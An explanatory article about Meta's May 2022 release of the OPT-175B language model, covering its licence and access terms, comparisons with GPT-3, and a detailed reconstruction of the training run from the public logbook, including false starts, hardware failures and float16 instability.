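# Meta's OPT-175B release and its public training logbook

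## What Meta released in May 2022 and who could use it

OPT-175B (Open Pre-trained Transformer) is a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, released it on 3 May 2022. Its researchers built the model to match the size and performance of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. They also published their code and a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty had recorded the training as it happened.

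In early 2022 outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an application programming interface, or API. They sent text to OpenAI's servers, paid by the word, and got text back. They did not get the model's weights (also called parameters), the 175 billion numbers set during training that determine its output. Without the weights, they could not run the model themselves, inspect it or alter it. *In the Name of Openness*, by the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2022), described GPT-3 as "application open but research closed".

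OpenAI defended the arrangement on three grounds, which Giansiracusa quotes. API sales paid for its research. The models were so large and costly to run that smaller firms could benefit from them only as a service. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back weights it had released.

Researchers who wanted weights had only much smaller models to work with. In February 2022 EleutherAI, a research collective, released one with 20 billion parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed it was the largest dense model with public weights. A dense model uses all its weights on every piece of text. Meta had already shared a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights at a time, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Black and colleagues argued that many abilities appear only above a certain size, so people outside a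 few companies could not study them. OPT-175B was almost nine times as large as EleutherAI's model.

### How engineers train such a model

Before training OPT-175B, engineers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the release, reports a collection of roughly 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes. The text was mostly English and included books, news stories, web pages and Reddit threads.

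The weights start out as random numbers. The model takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it one chance in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a large batch of text, about two million tokens for OPT-175B. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is:

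new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model's weights. Training wastes expensive computer time if the rate is too small, while too large a rate makes the weights overshoot and can cause the loss to rise. Engineers therefore usually plan a schedule in advance. Zhang and colleagues planned to raise the rate from zero over the first 2,000 updates, then lower it to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens, or about 150,000 updates at two million tokens per batch.

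All this happens on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. No single GPU can hold a model of this size. The weights alone take up hundreds of gigabytes, and AdamW, the update method Meta used, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, those averages add 1.4 terabytes, while each GPU in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes. So engineers spread the model over many GPUs, which sit in servers, or nodes, often eight to a node. Black and colleagues trained their 20-billion-parameter model on 96 GPUs in 12 nodes, and Meta used 992 GPUs for OPT-175B.

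The GPUs have to work in step because each update combines results from all of them, so one broken machine can stop the whole job. The program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which it can resume, so a crash erases only the work done since the last checkpoint.

### What was in the release, and on what terms

| Part of the release | Who could get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
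| Seven models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters | Anyone, by download | Noncommercial research licence |
| 66-billion-parameter model | Anyone, by download, from 23 May 2022 | Same licence |
| OPT-175B | Approved applicants | Same licence |
| Metaseq, the code for training and running the models | Anyone | Mostly the permissive MIT licence |
| Logbook | Anyone, in the metaseq repository | Open to read |

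The release did not include the training text. Zhang and colleagues named its sources, all publicly available, and described how they filtered them, but wrote that they would not distribute the assembled collection "at this time". An outsider could gather similar text, but not the identical dataset.

People at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial research laboratories could apply for access to the largest model. Meta AI argued in its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how such models work, and so had slowed progress on known faults such as bias and toxic output. It wanted more people to have a say in what counts as responsible use. The smaller models, trained on the same data with similar settings, would let researchers study the effect of size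 by itself. Joelle Pineau, a director of Meta's AI research, told IEEE Spectrum for its article *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) that she expected researchers to build applications on the model and to "pull it apart" in search of its flaws.

Meta justified publishing so much documentation by citing the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that had issued recommendations on publishing AI research responsibly, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had released governance guidance in March 2022. Zhang and colleagues presented the logbook, the code and the access to weights as their way of following this advice. They defended the limits on access separately, arguing that a noncommercial licence would direct effort towards measuring the model's limitations before anyone put it to broader commercial use.

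Meta also stood to gain from the release. The Next Web's *Meta’s free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* (2022) argued that outside experts would look for faults in the model without pay, and that appearing open might soften criticism of a secretive company. That was a journalist's inference, but Pineau acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that many groups inside Meta were interested in using OPT-175B commercially.

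Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* allowed users to copy, modify and share the software for noncommercial research only. It prohibited any commercial or production use, military purposes, work "in the service of nuclear technology", surveillance (including research on surveillance) and biometric processing. These bans also covered modified versions of the model and any text it produced. A breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice, without stating a reason. This was a real risk for a laboratory planning several years of work on the model. Meta still had less control than OpenAI had over its API, because it could withdraw permission but could not delete the copies researchers had downloaded.

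Several outlets nevertheless called the release "open source". The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) also reported that nobody could use the models commercially, a restriction that conflicts with the usual definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, objected when Meta later applied the label to another model, Llama 2. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The OPT licence excludes whole fields by name, so it fails the same test. The metaseq README, however, puts most of the code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Meta's own announcement distinguished "open source code" from "pretrained models".

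Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told IEEE Spectrum that the publication of the logbook was unprecedented as far as he knew, and very welcome, but that a model available only on request and for noncommercial use "falls short of truly open". Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that information about the process might be more useful to researchers than the model, according to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*. The logbook was also the most accessible part of the release, since reading it required neither Meta's approval nor a cluster of GPUs.

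### Who got access, and who could run the model

According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access to OPT-175B by 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after its release. Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. That is about 15% if the two counts are comparable, but they may not be, since several people at one university could each have applied while the university counted once among those granted access. Meta was also still reviewing requests and granting access gradually, so the remaining requests had not all been refused.

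Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an academic or industrial address and described their plans in detail, and its staff checked each request by hand. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they also favour people already established in the field, which is somewhat at odds with the aim of bringing in new voices. Even so, almost no outside institutions could examine GPT-3's weights before May 2022, so giving 668 institutions access to OPT-175B was a large change.

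An approved applicant still had to run the thing. Meta's engineers stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the arithmetic is short:

175 billion weights × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes

The larger version of Nvidia's V100, a GPU common in research clusters at the time, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Eleven of them would barely hold the model's weights, leaving almost no memory for the calculations. Meta said 16 V100s were enough to run the model. That many have 512 gigabytes in total and fill two eight-GPU servers. Meta presented this as a modest requirement, and it was modest compared with the 992 GPUs used in training.

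Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI told IEEE Spectrum that he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model", as quoted in *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had made a similar point in its second argument for its API. A small laboratory could get permission to inspect OPT-175B and still lack the machines to do so, whereas it could use GPT-3 through the API but not inspect it.

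The smaller models got around part of this problem. At two bytes per weight, the 6.7-billion-parameter version needs about 13 gigabytes and fits on a single GPU, though researchers cannot use it to study behavior that appears only at full size. Better compression also helped. In October 2022 a team from Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI described, in *GLM-130B* (2022), a 130-billion-parameter model that could be stored at four bits per weight with almost no loss in performance and run on four consumer graphics cards. The team attributed this to a property particular to their model, so the result did not automatically apply to OPT-175B. But it suggests that the hardware barrier Sap described was partly a software problem, and that it was already shrinking within months.

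Giansiracusa had raised a different doubt about the word "democratizing" two weeks after the release. Drawing on a post by Stanford researchers, he distinguished openness from democracy, which concerns how a group makes decisions together. Meta had widened access, but it alone had chosen the terms, the applicants and the forbidden uses. Giansiracusa still leaned towards Meta's approach, arguing that nobody can keep a technology secret forever, so it is better to study it and learn how to regulate it. To the fear that open weights would make misinformation cheap, he replied that OpenAI already sold text at a penny per 10,000 words.

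That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a penny was the price of OpenAI's cheapest model. At the top rate Giansiracusa gives, 7 cents per thousand words, the same amount of text cost 70 cents, which is still far less than a human writer charges. But OpenAI's main safeguard was always its ability to monitor customers and shut them out, rather than price. Giansiracusa responded that monitoring turns into content moderation, which platforms have found very hard to do well.

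### Whether OPT-175B could stand in for GPT-3

The value of this access depended on how closely OPT-175B resembled the model that researchers could not get. The comparisons below date from 2022, and other models have long since surpassed OPT-175B. Meta itself announced a more advanced model, LLaMA, in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story or answering school science questions, and followed OpenAI's published set-up as closely as they could. In the zero-shot version, where the prompt contains no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on a few others. Some of the remaining tasks had too few test questions for a conclusive comparison, including one with only 56. The team left two tasks out of the averages because each seemed to favour one family of models.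 One of these was a reading test. OPT did badly on it, but the team could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they ran GPT-3 through the API.

With one or several worked examples in the prompt, the comparison with GPT-3 is less clear. The paper's text describes average performance as similar, but the caption to the graph of those averages says OPT "lags behind GPT-3". The gap matters because GPT-3 had become famous for learning from a few examples.

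OPT-175B did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on bias. The CrowS-Pairs test pairs sentences that express a stereotype with sentences that don't, and its score reflects how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2, where higher is worse. OPT-175B did worse in most categories but better on religion. The two models scored almost the same on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes.

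The difference in toxicity was clearer. Zhang and colleagues had OPT-175B continue 10,000 prompts 25 times each, and it produced toxic text more often than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They suspected that unmoderated Reddit threads in the training data were the cause. Those threads may also explain why OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, since they contained many examples of it. But the comparison with GPT-3 was uncertain because the team could test that model only through OpenAI's API. They suspected that OpenAI might have added safety controls there that the original model lacked, which would account for some of the differences.

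Meta's researchers did not try to reduce OPT-175B's toxicity, saying their aim was to replicate GPT-3. They also reported that the model often got stuck repeating itself and handled direct instructions badly, tending to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

People continued to dispute whether Meta had replicated GPT-3. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research group Rethink Priorities, at first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication. His threshold was a difference of no more than 2% from GPT-3 on the same benchmarks, and by his estimate OPT-175B only just met it. Readers then objected that people who used both models found OPT much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less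 capable than GPT-3 overall, and that he would probably not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again.

The evidence for that reversal was mostly impressions, and published tests from the time are more favorable to Meta. BigScience, an open research project that trained a model of similar size, reproduced results from an independent set of English tests in *BLOOM* (2022). BigScience's model scored about the same as the original GPT-3 and below OPT. The GLM-130B team found that OPT-175B had no advantage over GPT-3, which is consistent with the two performing equally.

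Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing OPT-175B with different versions of GPT-3. By 2022 OpenAI was selling versions that it had trained further to follow instructions, and someone who tried both services side by side would have noticed that difference first. OPT-175B seems to have been a fair substitute for the GPT-3 of 2020 on short English tests, but it was a poor substitute for the product OpenAI's customers were using in May 2022.

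## Planning the training run and the attempts that failed

Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months and asked them for a finished model. Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, described the assignment in December 2022 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Most of the chronology below comes from two secondhand accounts. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) provides unofficial minutes of Zhang's talk, and *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes, summarises and quotes the logbook. The minutes cover whole weeks in a single sentence and give the amount of training text as 300 million tokens instead of 300 billion.

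The OPT paper has nineteen authors, so the five were presumably the people who ran the training. According to the course notes, their cluster had 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs. The machines were probably rented. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, notes that the logs are full of terms specific to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The logbook also gives the cost of idle machines: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." If that covers the whole cluster, it comes to $2.44 per GPU per hour, a believable rental price, and three months would have cost about $5.5 million.

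According to Lockwood's page, the training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. If the three-month assignment ended when the training did, it began in early October, which fits Teague's report that failed attempts took up the first month.

### Why the plan came to 33 days

According to Teague, the team knew from early calculations that the training would take about 33 days without interruption. Two figures that Meta published later give the same answer. Its last progress note puts the whole job at 4.30 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and its announcement gives a speed of 147 trillion operations per second for each GPU:

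4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (1,024 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

That allows about 19 seconds for each of the 150,000 updates. Meta AI described the speed as roughly 17% higher than Nvidia's researchers had published on similar hardware. In a discussion of the same kind of estimate with an EleutherAI engineer, the podcast Latent Space suggested a baseline of 115 trillion operations per second for an A100. At that speed the job would have taken 42 days.

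The total of 4.30 × 10²³ is harder to account for. The usual estimate, which the podcast also gives, is six operations per weight per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as many operations.

6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10²³

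At the same speed, that would take only 24 days. Meta's figure is more than a third higher, probably because memory was short. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Engineers often discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass, which amounts to a second forward pass.

According to the OPT paper, the model has 96 layers and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. A standard layer of that width has 12 × 12,288² weights, so the layers hold about 174 billion in total. The model also compares the tokens in each stretch of 2,048 with one another, a step called attention. These comparisons multiply activations by other activations, so a formula that estimates computation from the number of weights leaves them out.

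| Work | Operations (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes through the layers' weights | 3.13 |
| Repeating the forward pass through those weights | 1.04 |
| Comparing tokens in attention, including the repeat | 0.12 |
| Scoring the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens | 0.01 |
| Total | 4.30 |

The sum matches Meta's figure to three digits. Zhang and colleagues do not mention recomputation where they discuss training efficiency, but *LLM training at scale*, another page on Lockwood's site, lists FairScale, a Meta software library, among the systems that can do it. So recomputation almost certainly explains most of the gap, and it took about eight of the 33 days.

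The plan still left a modest margin of nearly two months to design the model, choose settings and recover from mistakes. Meta AI noted in its announcement that experiments can sometimes use ten times as much computing as the final training. The OPT team's entire allocation, including the final run, was less than three times what an uninterrupted run needed.

### Trial runs and ten false starts

The engineers began with "kitchen-sink" runs, as they called them, using a smaller model to test the training code, details of the model's design and different mixtures of text. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, these runs exposed serious problems in the dataset before the team started the month-long run.

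The OPT paper describes faults of this kind in the Pile, a text collection assembled by EleutherAI. Zhang and colleagues found that some parts of it tended to make the gradient suddenly spike in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Testing data on a model of that size takes less than a hundredth of the computing per token that OPT-175B needs. They dropped those parts, along with others they judged unsuitable. They also found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and removed near-copies from all their sources.

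Small trials were less useful for choosing settings. Zhang told the workshop that many of the stability problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scale. The abstract of another talk on OPT-175B, published by the engineering conference series @Scale, also mentions the limits of transferring results from small experiments. Google had the same trouble with PaLM. Its engineers tested settings on a 62-billion-parameter version, but according to Teague, they still had to work out how to adapt the learning rate to 540 billion parameters.

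So the team had to try things on large models, and in the first month it went through about ten false starts. The engineers started from settings that matched earlier work in their own laboratory. They then reduced the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update so that none grows too large. They moved towards the settings OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. They also adjusted gradient clipping, which limits how far one unusual batch of text can push the model. If the gradient's overall size, or norm, exceeds a chosen threshold, the program scales the whole gradient down to fit:

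clipped gradient = gradient × (threshold ÷ norm)

A low threshold protects the model from sudden jumps but also slows it down when a large step would help. The team often tried a change and then went back to the previous configuration.

The textbook advice is to change one thing at a time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about a later stage of model training, explains that if an engineer changes five things and the run recovers, nobody knows which change fixed it. Its example is a series of six runs, each meant to differ from the last in one respect, but the rule was hard to follow even there. One step in the book's table adds two mechanisms at once, and another changes both how the program averages the loss and the rewards it gives the model.

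Each test was far more expensive for the OPT team. Two days on the full cluster would have cost about $120,000 at the logbook's rate and covered only 6% of the planned training, so a setting could pass a two-day test and still fail in the third week. At ten attempts a month, or about three days each, the team could have properly compared perhaps ten settings one by one, and would have learned nothing about how they worked in combination.

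In the abstract of a 2023 talk, Zhang later acknowledged that the experimentation would appear "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice in isolation (sent to the seminar's mailing list by Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). According to Teague's minutes, there was no formal process for systematic experiments, and the engineers settled most decisions by debating them.

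Zhang and colleagues explain that their settings largely follow GPT-3's, partly to reduce the risk of instability. This let them benefit from experiments OpenAI had already run, and it was probably the best use of the time they had. But published settings were chosen on different machines with different code, so they may not work as well elsewhere. The team was surprised to find that the best settings seemed to differ even between the A100 and Nvidia's older V100.

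### The bug in tensor parallelism

Partway through these attempts the engineers found an error in their own code, in the part that handled tensor parallelism. This is a way of splitting a single matrix multiplication across several GPUs. Part of each layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *A*, applies a simple function *f* to every number in the result, and multiplies again by a matrix *B*:

y = f(xA)B

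In OPT-175B the matrix *A* alone has about 600 million weights. With two GPUs, engineers can cut *A* into a left half and a right half, and *B* into a top half and a bottom half. The first GPU works with *A*₁ and *B*₁ and the second with *A*₂ and *B*₂, and they add their results at the end:

y = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂

The answer is the same as before because *f* treats each number separately. Neither GPU needs the other's half of the weights, and they communicate only once in the forward pass, for the addition. The same method works with more GPUs.

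Neither Teague nor the course notes describe the error, but mistakes in this kind of code are hard to notice because they often don't crash the program. If one GPU's share were added to the sum twice, or the GPUs combined their gradients wrongly, the program would still produce numbers. The loss might even fall for a while, since training adjusts the weights to whatever calculation the code performs. The engineers would see a disappointing loss curve and could easily blame the weight decay.

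According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the bug wasted some of the early tuning runs. It also made their results unreliable, because the team had been comparing settings in a program that did not do what they thought it did. A setting they had rejected might have been fine, and one they had kept might have helped only because it partly compensated for the error.

The course notes recommend sending the same input through two pieces of code that should agree and comparing the outputs and gradients, which takes seconds. A model with 1.3 billion parameters fits on one GPU, so engineers can run it both whole and split across several. This check needs a handful of GPUs rather than a thousand, so it would have been easy to test one thing at a time here.

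After fixing the bug, the engineers made a few more adjustments and went ahead without repeating the earlier trials. Repeating them would have taken most of another month, leaving barely enough time for the 33-day run.

### Run 11, the first full-scale attempt

The team numbered its attempts, and each restart kept the number of the attempt it continued, so a logbook entry such as "12.52a" belongs to run 12. Run 11 was the first attempt at the full training. Teague describes its settings as "a set of best guesses", drawn from a month of trials that the bug had partly spoiled.

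The team soon had to stop and restart the run several times. Training was unstable, and the engineers noticed that the instability was connected with the loss scale, which sometimes fell to zero. The loss scale is a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. To stabilise training, they lowered the gradient clipping threshold and tried a formula from the research literature. GPUs also failed at random, and the team realised that it needed to keep some in reserve. This probably explains why the OPT paper reports 992 GPUs when the cluster had 1,024. Giving up the other 32, or four servers of eight, added only about a day to the plan.

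Whenever a run showed signs of trouble, the engineers could repair it or start a new one. To repair it, they went back to a checkpoint, changed a setting and resumed training. This preserved most of the progress, but it also kept the model's basic design and any damage that earlier training had done to its weights. Starting a new run would let them change anything, but they would lose all the progress.

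To finish by 6 January, the team would have to start any new run by about 4 December even if nothing went wrong, and by then the engineers knew that things would go wrong. They therefore had reason to decide early whether to restart. They had been monitoring the loss and other measurements throughout, and according to the course notes, this revealed major problems in run 11. The team then ended that run and started run 12.

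Several design changes date from around this point, though Teague's minutes do not make clear which of them the engineers tried in run 11 and which they saved for run 12. One was the function *f* in the formula above, known as the activation function. GPT-3 used one called GeLU, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), and the OPT team replaced it with the simpler ReLU:

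ReLU(x) = x if x is positive, otherwise 0

GeLU(x) ≈ 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)])

GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and the smoothing helps avoid a known fault in which parts of the network get stuck at zero and stop learning. But a common way of calculating GeLU involves x³, and the team's 16-bit format can only hold numbers up to 65,504. If the program calculates the cube in that format, any input above about 40 produces a number that is too large. ReLU doesn't have this problem, which is a plausible reason to give up this part of GPT-3's design in a run that already had numerical trouble.

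The engineers also changed how the model keeps track of word order. The model adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position in the text. The team had been computing these numbers with a fixed formula based on sine waves, and switched to having the model learn them during training. This change almost certainly came with run 12, because the weights of a half-trained model would already have adapted to the old position numbers.

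Zhang and colleagues report starting values of 0.1 for weight decay and 1.0 for gradient clipping. Run 12 differed from run 11 in several ways, so if it had gone better, the engineers could not have known which change was responsible. They had half their GPU time left and might have tested the changes separately, but that would have used up the days they needed for training. They started run 12 with all the changes, and it also became unstable.

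## Machine failures and unstable training in the final run

Engineers had to restart Run 12, which eventually produced OPT-175B, dozens of times. When a machine broke, they could replace it and continue with the same settings. Other restarts followed loss divergence, in which the loss rose and did not come back down even though every machine was working. The team then usually had to change something before restarting, or risk another divergence.

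### How often machines failed

Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and that the team replaced more than 100 nodes. They estimate that the training program also restarted itself 70 or more times. That makes about 105 restarts, or nearly two a day.

The figure of 70 is rough. Zhang and colleagues got it by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of nodes replaced, which assumes that each restart removed exactly one node. One logbook entry, "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", appears to record two replacements at once. A job can also crash without leaving a faulty node behind, so the real number could be lower or higher.

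The individual machines were not especially fragile. At eight GPUs to a node, 992 GPUs fill 124 nodes. If those nodes failed 105 times in eight weeks, each one ran for about 66 days between failures. But a failure anywhere stopped the whole job:

66 days ÷ 124 nodes ≈ 13 hours between failures

The failures probably came in clusters. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's records show more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period, compared with about 26 at the average pace. The count includes infrastructure and other outside causes as well as hardware.

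In their study of three other clusters, *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found bursts of errors. Two of the clusters, with 2,240 and 7,534 A100 GPUs, each had a memory error that the hardware could not correct about every 47 hours. At those rates per GPU, 992 GPUs would have one every four to fifteen days. The comparison is crude, since error rates varied a lot between clusters, but it suggests that most of Meta's failures had other causes.

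### From a failed node to a resumed run

*Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes several short logbook entries from different incidents that together show how a repair went. A typical one begins "Node failure at ~1950 steps", where a step is one update of the weights. When a node fails, the GPUs on the other nodes finish their share of the update and then sit idle. The engineers spent much of the day watching graphs of the loss and signals from the machines to see when progress had stopped.

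To find the faulty node in a manual restart, the engineers paused the run and tested the cluster with a series of diagnostics. They needed the tests because the first error message may come from a healthy machine that has lost contact with a broken one. They replaced any node that failed (one logbook instruction reads "We need to swap out 68") and cordoned it off so that the job could not use it again.

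Another entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". Requeueing puts the job back in line for the repaired set of machines, where it loads the last checkpoint. A checkpoint has to include AdamW's running averages as well as the weights, or the first updates after a restart would be badly scaled. By the figures given earlier, the weights and averages together take up about 1.75 terabytes. The checkpoint also has to include the position in the training text, so that training does not skip or repeat material.

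The amount of work lost in a failure depended on how often the program saved a checkpoint. If it saved one every 250 updates, for example, checkpoints would be about 80 minutes apart and an average failure would erase 40 minutes of work. Over 105 failures, that would add up to nearly three days, not counting time for diagnosis and repair.

### Why the team kept spare nodes

The training code divided the model and its data among a fixed number of GPUs, so the job could not continue with one node fewer. If the team had no spare, all the other nodes would sit idle until the cloud provider supplied one. Meta's team seems to have kept four nodes in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that a team that later trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 nodes also kept four spare nodes.

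A warning in the logbook puts the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour. If that price covers the whole cluster, the four spare nodes account for only about $78 of it. Keeping them idle for 56 days would cost $105,000, as much as stopping the entire cluster for 42 hours, or 24 minutes for each of the 105 restarts. The spare nodes saved money if the average restart would otherwise have meant waiting longer than that for a new machine.

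According to a logbook entry that a commenter quoted on Hacker News, the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to replenish the spare nodes.

### How 16-bit arithmetic loses small gradients

The second kind of trouble involved how the program stored numbers. The team used a format called float16, which has one bit for a number's sign, five for its exponent (roughly, how large or small it is) and ten for its digits. The smallest positive number it can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Anything less than half of that rounds to zero, and gradients can easily be that small. When a weight's gradient rounds to zero, that batch of text provides no information about how to adjust the weight.

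To avoid this, the program multiplies the loss by the loss scale before it calculates the gradients. Each gradient measures how fast the loss changes, so every gradient grows by the same factor. The program divides by that factor again, in a more precise format, before it updates the weights. With a loss scale of 1,024, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ survives:

Without scaling: 10⁻⁸ → 0

With scaling: 10⁻⁸ × 1,024 ≈ 10⁻⁵ → stored → 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1,024 ≈ 10⁻⁸

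The scale cannot be arbitrarily large, because float16 also has a maximum of 65,504. At a scale of 1,024, any gradient above about 64 is too big to store. OPT-175B's training program therefore adjusted the scale during training, a method called dynamic loss scaling. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on another family of language models, describes how the method periodically tests larger values to find the largest that does not cause an overflow. When an overflow occurs, such programs usually skip that update and halve the scale.

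Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they averaged gradients from *N* GPUs. Adding the gradients before dividing by *N* could produce a number that was too large, while dividing each by *N* before adding could produce one that was too small. So they divided by √*N* before adding and again after. With 100 GPUs, that would mean dividing by ten twice.

### Warning signs before a divergence

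A few overflows are normal, and the loss scale recovers from them. But ten in a row reduce it from 1,024 to 1, where it no longer protects small gradients. Below 1, it shrinks them, so more of them round to zero. According to *Cerebras-GPT*, a few very large values can hold the scale down, so that other weights receive distorted gradients or none, and the resulting updates make the problem worse.

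As in run 11, the loss scale tended to crash to zero when the loss diverged. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the activations, or intermediate results, in the model's last layer also tended to spike. The team tracked their norm, which for a list of 12,288 numbers is:

norm = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₁₂₂₈₈²)

The two signs are plausibly linked. If activations grow until they overflow during the forward pass, the loss is no longer a valid number. Lowering the loss scale cannot fix that, so the program keeps halving it until it is close to zero. However, Zhang and colleagues reported only a correlation and did not establish causation. According to Teague, trouble with the loss scale often came before the instability, so the engineers could use it as a warning.

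The team also used both measurements to decide where to restart. The latest checkpoint was often a poor choice after a divergence, because training might already have become unstable before the loss rose. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit. They could check the loss scale in the record, but they had to resume the run, usually with a lower learning rate, to see whether the activation norm would fall.

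Restarting from an earlier checkpoint was safer but more expensive. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) explains that a divergence wastes both the GPU time since the checkpoint and the idle time during the restart. At 19 seconds per update, discarding 1,000 updates meant the OPT team lost more than five hours of training, worth about $13,000.

### What the engineers changed during the run

| Change | What Zhang and colleagues reported |
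|---|---|
| Lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint | The run recovered and continued |
| Cutting the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, early in training | Helped with stability |
| Replacing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Progress soon stalled, so the team went back to AdamW |
| Resetting the loss scale | Fixed some divergences but not others |
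| Installing a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training library | Eased the pressure on activation norms and sped up training |

The engineers relied most on lowering the learning rate, which they did several times. The starting value may have contributed to the instability. In the OPT paper, the peak rate generally falls as the models get larger, from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the 66-billion-parameter model, but rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for OPT-175B. The higher rate can't be the whole explanation, because according to Teague, the team found the 66-billion-parameter model even more unstable despite its lower rate.

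With the lower clipping threshold, a gradient with a norm of 3 shrank to a tenth of its size instead of a third. AdamW already adjusts for the typical size of each weight's gradient, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would have made little difference. The lower threshold mattered mainly for unusually large gradients.

Plain SGD uses the update formula given earlier, with one learning rate for all the weights. AdamW in effect gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent history of its gradients. Teague's minutes describe the team's experiment as an approximation of SGD, so it may not have been a fair test of SGD itself. Even so, the team had a deadline and couldn't use a method that stopped making progress, even if it was stable.

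The mixed results from resetting the loss scale make sense if the divergences had more than one cause. A reset would help after a brief burst of overflows, but if the activations were still growing, the scale would soon fall again. Updating the Megatron library would not normally change what the model is meant to calculate, only how the GPUs carry it out. If the update eased the pressure on the activations, some of the instability probably came from the software rather than the team's settings.

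None of this amounts to a controlled test. When a run recovers after a change, the cause may be the change or luck. *To FP8 and Back Again* gives an idea of how much luck can matter. It reports 188 training runs of a small language model that were identical except for the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Eighteen of those runs, just under 10%, diverged. The OPT team repeatedly saw training recover after they lowered the learning rate, which makes that remedy more convincing than the ones they tried only once or twice.

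Google's engineers dealt with the problem differently when they trained PaLM. According to Teague's notes on another talk at the same workshop, they found that spikes in the loss seemed to go with particular batches of text. They restarted training from a point before the spike and skipped a few batches, which does not require a lower learning rate.

### The choice of number format

According to Teague's minutes, Susan Zhang acknowledged when taking questions after her workshop talk that not using bfloat16, another 16-bit format, had been an oversight. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits instead of float16's five, which gives it about the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it can store a gradient of 10⁻⁸ without scaling. It is less precise because it has fewer bits left for digits. Just above 1, its numbers are 1/128 apart, compared with 1/1,024 in float16.

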